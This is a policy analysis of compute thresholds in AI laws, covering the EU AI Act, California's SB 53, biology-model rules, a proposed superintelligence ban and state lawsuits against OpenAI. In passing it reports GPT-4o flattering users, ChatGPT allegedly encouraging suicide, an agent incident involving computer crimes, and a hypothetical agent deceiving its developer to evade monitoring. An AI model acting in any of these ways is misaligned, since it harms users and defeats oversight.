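By the end of 2030, the relative threshold is almost 30,000 times the falling one. Which to use depends on whether the law is meant to track the leading companies or a level of danger, and lawmakers would still have to choose between those aims however much the thresholds were technically refined.

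Companies like a rising threshold because it is predictable, but the schedule is a guess about the future. In the table, the threshold rises too slowly to keep up with the largest training runs. If investment stalled and the largest run stayed at 10^27, the doubling threshold would pass it in the spring of 2030 and cover no new models.

A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated models steadiest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run through 2028. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models, with 11 in the median scenario. But developers need to know the size of the largest run to tell whether the law applies to them, and the companies behind the largest runs mostly keep that figure secret. A regulator would have to publish a number regularly, perhaps based on confidential reports.

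One company's larger training run can also release its competitors from their duties. If the EU had set its threshold at a tenth of the largest run, the release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have dropped out of the upper tier, although nothing about them had changed. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was more than a year old and weaker than some of them, would have stayed in.

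A US export rule of January 2025 tied its threshold partly to the best open-weight model. It restricted the export of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. The Department of Commerce abandoned the rule that May. The exemption makes more sense for export controls than for safety duties, because a model can still be dangerous when a stronger one is freely available.

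The falling threshold is the only one of the four that tracks models' abilities, but it would be the hardest to put into practice. Nobody knows the rate of efficiency gains well enough to write it into a statute, and the table shows how widely the results of plausible rates differ after three years. The rule would also cover a growing number of small developers as powerful models become cheaper to train. To keep the burden reasonable, a legislature would have to combine it with another criterion, such as the developer's size or the model's actual abilities.

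### Who can change the number

Since no automatic rule works well, most laws leave the correction to an official body or to the legislature itself.

#### The European Commission

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of ability, but it can't replace the underlying test of high-impact capabilities.

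The threshold is still at its original 10^25, and the Act offers limited guidance on when to move it. Its examples of developments that might require a change are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they produce the same ability from less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford to train models above it. Both have happened since 2023, so the Commission could justify a change in either direction.

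The European Commission is under less pressure to update its threshold than an American regulator with the same number would be, because a badly placed threshold does not decide every case. Providers can rebut a model's classification, and the Commission can designate models itself, though both are slow ways to correct a threshold because they work one model at a time.

#### California

In California only the legislature can change the number. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation. The final version instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

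The department's instructions support a higher threshold. It is instructed to make sure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier. A threshold of 10^26 increasingly fails to do this, because models well behind the leaders can exceed it. The department is not directly instructed to consider whether models below the threshold have become dangerous, although it could raise this under the law's general purposes.

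California also has to consider what other governments do. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A federal threshold of 10^25 would put pressure on California to lower its own threshold tenfold.

LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended several ways to keep definitions current in its comments on a draft of the California report, including a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and a body with the information and expertise to make updates. SB 53 provides for reviews, but the body that conducts them can only advise. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold and, as a useful safeguard, kept the original 10^26 in force until the agency adopted a replacement.

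*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

#### Federal agencies

A federal agency can usually revise a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, but the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final decision. Companies can then ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to keep the order's reporting threshold up to date. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

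*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that recent court decisions have made agencies' revisions easier to challenge in court. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (Chevron deference). The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance.

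Suppose Congress passed a law on "the most advanced AI models" and left the Commerce Department to decide which models qualified. If Commerce first set the threshold at 10^26 and later lowered it to 10^25, the newly covered companies could argue that their models were nowhere near the most advanced and that Congress had never clearly authorised the extension, and they might well win. Commerce would be in a stronger position if the statute gave 10^26 as a starting figure and expressly allowed the agency to raise or lower it for stated reasons. If the statute simply fixed the number, Commerce generally could not change it.

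According to the paper, a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge, while one in a regulation can draw on an agency's expertise and be changed more often. Many American laws use both, with a broad definition from Congress and a detailed one from an agency.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The choice of number became a political argument in October 2026, over a draft federal bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its Advanced AI Framework that June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.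 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The next day, David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used by the leading models, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns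 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. The gap may be larger than he said. If training compute had grown 4.6 times a year since Grok-3, the largest runs would have reached almost 7 × 10^27 operations by that November. Many start-ups can also afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

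The objection is much weaker against the framework's full test, which adds revenue and spending conditions to the compute threshold. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 were mostly giants such as Google, Meta and Huawei, or leading laboratories such as OpenAI. Inflection AI and Mistral best fit Sacks's description of a burdened start-up, and the added conditions would probably have excluded both. If the October draft kept those conditions, a small company could train a model far above 10^25 without being covered. More companies will pass $500 million as the industry grows, so "eventually" may prove correct, but a company of that size can afford to write a safety framework.

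Anthropic argues for a low threshold because training costs are falling. Its framework says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may decrease, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. On the central efficiency estimate, 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 can train a model about as capable as 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP could in October 2023. Anthropic's threshold therefore corresponds to a somewhat more capable model than Biden's 10^26 did in 2023, even though the number is lower. Someone who thought 10^26 was a sensible threshold then has little reason to call 10^25 too strict now.

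Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak, though mostly not over compute. Stanciuc reports complaints that it set no standards or licensing for the evaluators who would check the models, and that it made a dangerous model too hard to block. Cimino and Mowshowitz used the bill's "risk thresholds" to mean the amount of harm that would justify blocking a model. The draft had copied those thresholds from California. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause that would override some state laws.

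Combining a low compute threshold with a test of the developer's size seems a better answer to Sacks than raising the compute threshold. It exempts small companies directly and makes it harder for a large company to stay outside the law by training a capable model efficiently. But a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply would still be exempt under Anthropic's framework, however low the compute threshold.

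## Covering specialised models with dangerous capabilities

Lowering a compute threshold extends regulation to general-purpose models trained with less compute, but not to models too specialised to belong to the regulated category. The EU's upper tier is for general-purpose models, and the American state laws cover only foundation models. A model trained only on genetic sequences can fall outside both, regardless of its capabilities.

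Most of the debate concerns biology. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes biological design tools as models that generate or evaluate DNA, RNA and proteins, or predict what genetic variants do. These tools help researchers find drugs and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a disease more dangerous.

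### The 10^23 threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 addressed the problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA sequences. The reporting duty began at 10^23 operations for these models, compared with 10^26 for general models. The rule ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^23 operations on H100 chips cost about $140,000, so a well-funded university laboratory could have trained a model above the threshold. The EU later used the same figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general, whereas the order used it to identify specialised models.

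The order's main definition would probably have missed specialised models, because it required broad training data and, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out, usefulness across a wide range of contexts. The order's numerical test included neither condition.

The table compares three leading biology models with the thresholds. The Evo 2 estimate applies the standard formula to 40 billion parameters and the 9.3 trillion tokens that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report. Each token is a single letter of genetic code. The ESM3 figure comes from its developer, and the AlphaFold 3 figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

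| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2 (DNA and RNA), largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | 22% | 2.2% |
| ESM3 (proteins), largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1.1% |
| AlphaFold 3 (structures of proteins and other molecules) | About 4 × 10^22 | 40% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Evo 2 and ESM3 are well above the order's biology threshold but far below the EU's upper threshold and California's. AlphaFold 3 is below all three. The order might not have covered it at any size, because AlphaFold models learn from the known structures of proteins, so it is debatable whether their training data is "primarily" sequences.

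The word "primarily" also creates a problem for general models. Suppose a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens, a tenth of them genetic sequences. It would be trained on three times as much biological data as a specialised model trained on a trillion tokens of DNA, but only the 10^26 threshold would have applied because its data is not primarily biological. A rule based on the amount or type of biological data would treat the two models more consistently.

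### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit. It attributed the most serious risks to highly capable general-purpose models, as well as to "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The declaration is unusual among government descriptions of the frontier because it includes narrow models.

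The declaration creates no duties, and it would be hard to base any on its wording. It refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but doesn't explain which models a narrow one should be compared with. If the comparison is with general models, a DNA model might count as frontier because it beats every chatbot at genetics. If it is with other DNA models, the best one always counts, even if it is harmless. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul six months later went back to covering only general-purpose models.

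### Whether current laws could cover a biology model

Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the compute that the European Commission associates with general-purpose models, but it generates genetic sequences, and the Commission's criterion also requires a model to generate language, images or video. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory argue that Evo 2 is general because it can do several tasks, such as writing new sequences and predicting the effects of mutations. That argument looks unlikely to succeed, because the Commission gives a music model as an example of a narrow model.

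Some protein design tools, including MP4 and Pinal, take requests in plain English. As with the music model, this doesn't make them general.

The Commission can't designate a model for the upper tier if it falls outside the general-purpose category, however dangerous it is. The Act's duty to assess biological risks as systemic risks therefore doesn't cover specialised biology models outside that category. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* makes nine recommendations for improving those assessments, all within the regime for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so many biology models would be exempt even if the definition of a general-purpose model changed.

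The first step is easier to meet in California, New York and Illinois. Evo 2 arguably qualifies as a foundation model, because its training data comes from all domains of life and its developers meant others to adapt it. But its training compute is about a forty-fifth of the threshold in these states' laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act.

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would remove the generality requirement but still not cover existing biology models. According to a summary on the bill tracker Congress Docket, it defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The summary mentions no condition about breadth, so a biology model of that size would be covered, but none comes close to the threshold. A clause that lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress, is more useful for covering specialised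 models.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list 19 biosecurity proposals from the current Congress, and none of their summaries mentions a threshold for biological models. Several of the bills concern data or laboratories. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, for example, would require synthetic DNA manufacturers to screen their customers and the sequences they order.

To close this gap, the Harvard report recommends that Congress let a federal body regulate models that fall below the compute thresholds for general-purpose AI but either exceed a set level of biological capability or have "been trained on biological data". The training-data condition is far too broad if read literally, because nearly every large language model was trained on biology textbooks. The capability condition is more promising, and *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*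 (Lee, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its framework, developed for the research institute RAND, identifies hazardous capabilities, sets a risk threshold for each, and pairs them with policy responses. Regulators could prepare a response in advance and apply it only if a tool reaches the threshold.

### How many biological tools are of concern

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated biological tools in Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results for 57 state-of-the-art tools:

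- 13 were rated Red, meaning high concern.
- 15 were rated Amber, meaning that someone should assess them case by case.
- The other 29 were in neither group.

According to *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper that builds on the index, the ratings draw on how relevant a tool's abilities are to misuse, how mature the tool is and how easily people can obtain it. Availability is an important addition because the compute thresholds in the state laws apply equally whether a developer keeps a model on a private server or lets anyone download it.

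Almost a quarter of the tools were rated Red, but the index covered only advanced tools, so this share does not apply to biological AI in general. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to. It doesn't show that anyone has misused the tool or that a person without laboratory skills could. Still, 13 Red tools are enough to show that the gap in the law matters in practice.

Epoch AI surveyed about 370 biological models in early 2025 and found safeguards in only about 3%, or roughly 11 models. Safeguards may not last once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how the makers of Evo 1, Evo 2's predecessor, left some virus data out of its training as a precaution. Other researchers then restored much of what was missing by fine-tuning the published model.

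RAND's index is a snapshot, so the institute is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear. It will include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics entered by its developers. RAND stresses that this will not be a safety certificate. If the calculator works, developers could use it to find out early whether their particular tool is a concern, which neither the Bletchley wording nor the order's 10^23 threshold allowed them to do.

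### The argument over separate rules

Those who want separate rules argue that the laws fit these models poorly. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argued that proposals written for large language models may work less well for biological design tools, because these need less compute and their developers often release them openly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects narrow, specialist tools to need different interventions from frontier models. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls such tools "a different threat surface" from language models.

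Others are more concerned about general models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats language models as the nearer-term risk and design tools as a later one. A specialised tool usually needs an expert to choose the inputs and interpret the results, whereas a chatbot can explain things to a beginner. AI agents could weaken this distinction by operating the specialised tools themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers this possibility.

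The rise of agents supports both sides. If the danger comes from an agent combined with a design tool, regulating the agent's developer is a sensible place to start, and SB 53 already does that for the largest companies. But someone can also combine an open-weight general model below the compute threshold with a biology model that anyone can download, and no frontier law would apply to either model. Limiting access to the riskiest tools would reduce what every agent can do with them, including agents that the frontier laws don't cover.

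Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, questions whether AI should be the focus. Pathogens can cause great harm without it, so Batalis wants policies that counter biological threats whatever their source. Screening DNA orders, for example, works the same way whether a person, a chatbot or a design tool produced the sequence. But screening can't fully replace rules on models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that current screening compares orders with lists of known threats, and a tool that designs new sequences can produce ones that are on no list.

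Regulation could also burden research. The Belfer Center, which published the Harvard report, warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical innovation and that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. How much regulation slows innovation depends on what it requires. Under the 2023 order, developers only had to report, which is a small cost next to a $140,000 training run. Licensing every model above 10^23 operations would burden a university group with no compliance staff much more.

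Restricting access to a model hinders researchers more than classifying it does. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, which let scientists submit queries but not run or adapt the model. After they objected, the company released the code and gave non-commercial researchers the parameters on request. EvolutionaryScale compromised differently with ESM3, selling access to the full model and publishing a smaller, less capable version for academics.

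NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants developers to manage access by risk level. Its four-level framework distinguishes between letting people query a tool online and giving them the whole model. Each level specifies how to check the user, their institution and the project. A group of university researchers has proposed five tiers for biological data, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and only a small, newly generated subset would be restricted. Both schemes would restrict ordinary research less than a single threshold, because a large model with harmless abilities stays in a low tier. But small developers would need help to run them, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the government host the tools on a shared, monitored platform.

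Specialised biology models seem to need their own rules, but a compute threshold is a poor basis for them. A threshold of 10^23 operations would include any large model of harmless plant genomes and leave out smaller models with worrying capabilities. Because these models' capabilities depend heavily on their training data, the type of data and the results of expert assessment are better triggers. A compute threshold could still be used for a simple reporting requirement.

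### Exempting narrow systems from a ban

Some proposals instead use the same category to decide which AI development may continue. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but supports continued work on "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Exempting uses such as weather forecasting and cancer research makes a ban much easier to support.

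The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly follows this logic. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This part of the definition excludes a program that only plays chess, however well it plays. But the definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, with no requirement that it be broad, and the summary contains no express exemption for narrow systems.

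Any one of the bill's "precursor" traits is enough for a ban, which leaves narrow systems much more exposed to one. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first of the six traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Neither requires a system to be general. The table applies the broad definition and these two traits to four invented systems.

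| System | Matches people across a broad range of tasks? | Has one of the two traits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather model | No | No |
| DNA design model | No | No |
| Model that only writes and runs machine-learning experiments | No | Yes, if it does this well |
| Leading general model, sold only for insurance work | Probably | Probably |

The third system is the difficult one. The AI Office once suggested that a model trained only on code was narrow, and a developer might reasonably have relied on that, but the same model could be illegal under this bill. The sponsors may well intend this, since a system that speeds up AI research could bring superintelligence closer even if it can do nothing else. But then the exemption depends on a narrow system's purpose, and being narrow is no longer enough to qualify.

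The fourth system's advertised use can't determine whether the ban covers it, and the same is true under the EU's definition. Whoever enforced the ban would also have to find out what the model could do after some fine-tuning, because the bill includes systems that are easy to modify. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt.

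An exemption is easiest to apply when a model's output has few uses beyond its intended one. A weather model produces maps of temperature and pressure, and an inspector can confirm this quickly from its design. Almost any task can be expressed in text or code, so a workable exemption might list types of system by their inputs and outputs and leave anything that produces language or code to individual review. A company could still get around this by connecting many exempt models through an ordinary program to make a system broader than any of its parts, so inspectors would have to examine the combined system as well.

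*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and *Reason* notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Given these penalties, the maker of a borderline narrow tool would probably want written clearance before starting work, so the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to classify narrow systems anyway.

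A DNA design model would easily get such clearance if breadth were the only criterion. Proposals of this kind mainly address loss of control of general AI, so they can reasonably leave biological misuse to other laws. But in the United States and the EU, those laws do not yet include rules for the model itself.

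## Checking which deployed models and harms a frontier-only law misses

Specialised models are a small part of what the frontier laws leave out. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also don't cover most general-purpose models, most of the harm that people currently blame on AI, or companies that sell products built on a model they did not train. These gaps need different remedies. For example, lowering the compute threshold would cover more models but would not extend a law about mass casualties to bad medical advice.

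California's SB 53 is the best of the three laws to examine because the other two use nearly the same definitions and the record of how legislators narrowed SB 53 is public.

### General models below the threshold

In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT and one of the most widely used in the world. OpenAI reported that March that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. In April, it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a fault that can lead a chatbot to agree with a user's delusions. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took less than half of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model under California's SB 53, so the law would not have applied to GPT-4o even if it had been in force at the time.

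The July 2025 version of the bill, SB 53, could have covered such a model. It applied to any "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that a large developer's duties extended to its foundation models in general. The company had to publish a safety protocol, report on each new foundation model by its release, and notify the state of critical incidents involving any of them. It could leave a model out of the protocol if that model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to describe how it made such exclusions.

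Suppose a company had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 3 × 10^25. The July version of the bill would have covered both, but by September, amendments had excluded the second. The September analysis from the same body, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

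The change exempted the smaller models of the largest companies, which can handle the paperwork most easily. It did not help small companies, because the July version already excluded any company that had never trained a model above 10^26. A better defence of the change is that a company's smaller models are usually weaker than its biggest one, so assessing them adds little. That holds for models released together, but a small model released two years later may well be stronger than the large one that brought the company under the law.

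The amendments also removed a form of monitoring. The July version required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature on finding that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage it. Regulating those developers would still have required a new law. In the final text, the legislature only acknowledges that these developers' models may become dangerous and that more legislation may then be needed.

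In the EU, duties begin at around 10^23 FLOP, far lower than in California. At this lower tier, the rules on documentation, copyright and training data mean that the AI Office knows which company to question and can request its documentation. The rules do not require the provider to test whether the model gives dangerous advice, so although this tier covers many more models than California's law, it covers few additional kinds of harm.

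California also has some regulation below its compute threshold. The summary at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes an existing law that requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The law applies to substantial modifications as well as new systems and has no compute threshold. The requirement resembles one of the EU's lower-tier duties, and critics of SB 53 tend to overlook it.

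### Harms that are not catastrophes

A law can cover a model but exclude most of the harm it does. SB 53 counts deaths and injuries towards its threshold of 50 only if they come from a "single incident". If a chatbot's advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 households, each would presumably be a separate incident and none would count. The bill's July version referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed some harms to be added together, but its threshold was higher, at 100 people.

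The law also excludes some very large harms. The July version listed assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, but the final law counts only cyberattacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That part of the definition therefore excludes an attack in which a hacker closely directs the model throughout, however much damage the attack does.

The legislators knew that SB 53 mostly leaves out the problems AI has already caused. The committee's September analysis lists seven of them: deepfakes, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations, environmental damage, copyright infringement and lost jobs. It contrasts these with the less established risks that SB 53 mostly addresses, such as loss of human control over AI.

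In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado writes that the code of practice narrows the EU's definition of systemic risk to four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

#### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without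 proper consent. The suits also mention poor tax advice.

None of this would count as a catastrophic risk under California's definition unless dozens of people were hurt at once. OpenAI's current leading models must have taken well over 10^26 operations to train, so the law misses these harms because of how it defines harm, not because of its compute threshold.

The states instead rely on consumer protection laws, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A deception claim doesn't depend on whether the product's model was trained with 10^22 operations or 10^27. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. SB 53 could achieve less because it mainly requires disclosure. OpenAI responds that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate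 protections.

These suits had precedents. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* reports that in February 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools against AI products. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot in 2026, when it sued the company behind Character.AI. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that June. The Florida Attorney General's Office bases its case on the state's law against unfair trade practices, which lets it pursue officers who directed or knowingly permitted deception.

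Existing law has limits, though. The claims are still allegations, and a court can usually act only after somebody has been hurt. Deception claims also depend on what a company has said, so one that made no statements about safety would be harder to sue for misleading people, although the states could still argue that its conduct was unfair. The outcome in Florida could depend largely on whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product, a platform or a form of protected speech. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes this as the most consequential part of the case.

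The October suits also cover matters that frontier laws were written for. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. Some states want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

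Even here, SB 53 might not require a report. Loss of control is a reportable incident in California only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would have to qualify on another ground, for instance that the agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Companies that build on somebody else's model

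In the AlienChat case, a Chinese court blamed the makers of a chat application for its obscene output, rather than the developer of the underlying model. A law that regulated only the model's developer would not have covered the application's makers.

California's SB 53 would impose no duties on the makers of such an application, because they did not train the model. The model's supplier might have duties, but these would concern weapons and cyberattacks, not obscene chats. Most companies that fine-tune a model likewise have no duties under the law.

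Other laws cover more than the original developer. Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, extended a developer's obligations to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system, especially when the change creates a new risk of discrimination, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. The test depends on the effect of the change, so a small but harmful modification can meet it.

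China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, whether or not the provider trained the model. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

The Chinese measures have the opposite gap from California's SB 53. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company could train the most capable model in the world and keep it for its own research without having to comply. SB 53 covers that situation and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks.

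#### A ban on one use

The EU took a similar approach to China's when it banned one specific use of AI. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of the model's size or who trained it. It covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

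This suits "nudification" apps, whose operators don't need a model of their own because anyone can download an image generator and build a website around it. The ban also affects general-purpose systems. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the market unless it has adequate safeguards against making such material, such as detecting abusive requests. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

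Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. This suggests that the ban will be difficult to enforce against operators outside Europe, though one day is too short to judge a law.

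The Commission evidently expects this, because it also put pressure on the companies that lead people to the apps. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces formal questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Regulators often need an intermediary such as an app store to enforce a rule on use, because the operators it covers may have neither a known address nor a valuable business to protect, unlike the few companies that a frontier law applies to.

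### How much lies below the threshold

The American frontier laws cover very few models. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, only three of the 324 or more models above 10^23 FLOP, less than 1%, had passed the laws' threshold of 10^26. That share will rise as training runs grow, but most models will still be below the threshold.

The number of models is a poor guide to how much they are used, because many have hardly any users and a few have hundreds of millions. Companies rarely publish user numbers for individual models, so nobody can calculate what share of all AI use involves models below the 10^26 threshold. GPT-4o shows that this share can be very large for a time. The ten nudification sites together had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. These figures can include many visits by the same person, but they still show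 that even a disreputable niche can have a large audience.

The evidence is better on how long abilities take to spread. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to 12 months earlier. Models that small almost certainly fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter model, which fits on such a card when compressed, would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, 14 times the 36 trillion used for the most heavily trained small model in the Commission's annex.

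DeepSeek-V3 is a larger model, but it was trained with only a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold. It came out seven months after GPT-4o and placed above it in Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking.

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than these comparisons suggest, because developers of small models have strong reasons to tune them for well-known benchmarks, and a model can match a leader's test scores without matching its performance on long, untidy tasks. Still, the lag matters for the dangers that frontier laws address, such as the cyberattack skills that led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict their models in the spring of 2026. If the 2025 lag also applied to those skills, models with similar ability would be running on home computers between the autumn of 2026 and the spring of 2027, and SB 53 would not apply to those models.

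### What incident records can show

Existing records of AI incidents cannot show whether models above or below the threshold cause more harm.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system and the people harmed, but not the system's training compute. To sort its entries by the American threshold, a researcher would have to find out which model was involved, which news reports often don't mention, and then estimate its compute. The database also depends on what journalists cover, so it may miss a harmful answer from an obscure application that would have been reported had it come from ChatGPT.

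Comparing raw incident counts would be misleading even with perfect reporting. Suppose a product with 500 million users had 90 incidents and one with five million users had ten. The first product would have nine times as many incidents, but the second would have about 11 times as many per user. Calculating these rates requires data on use.

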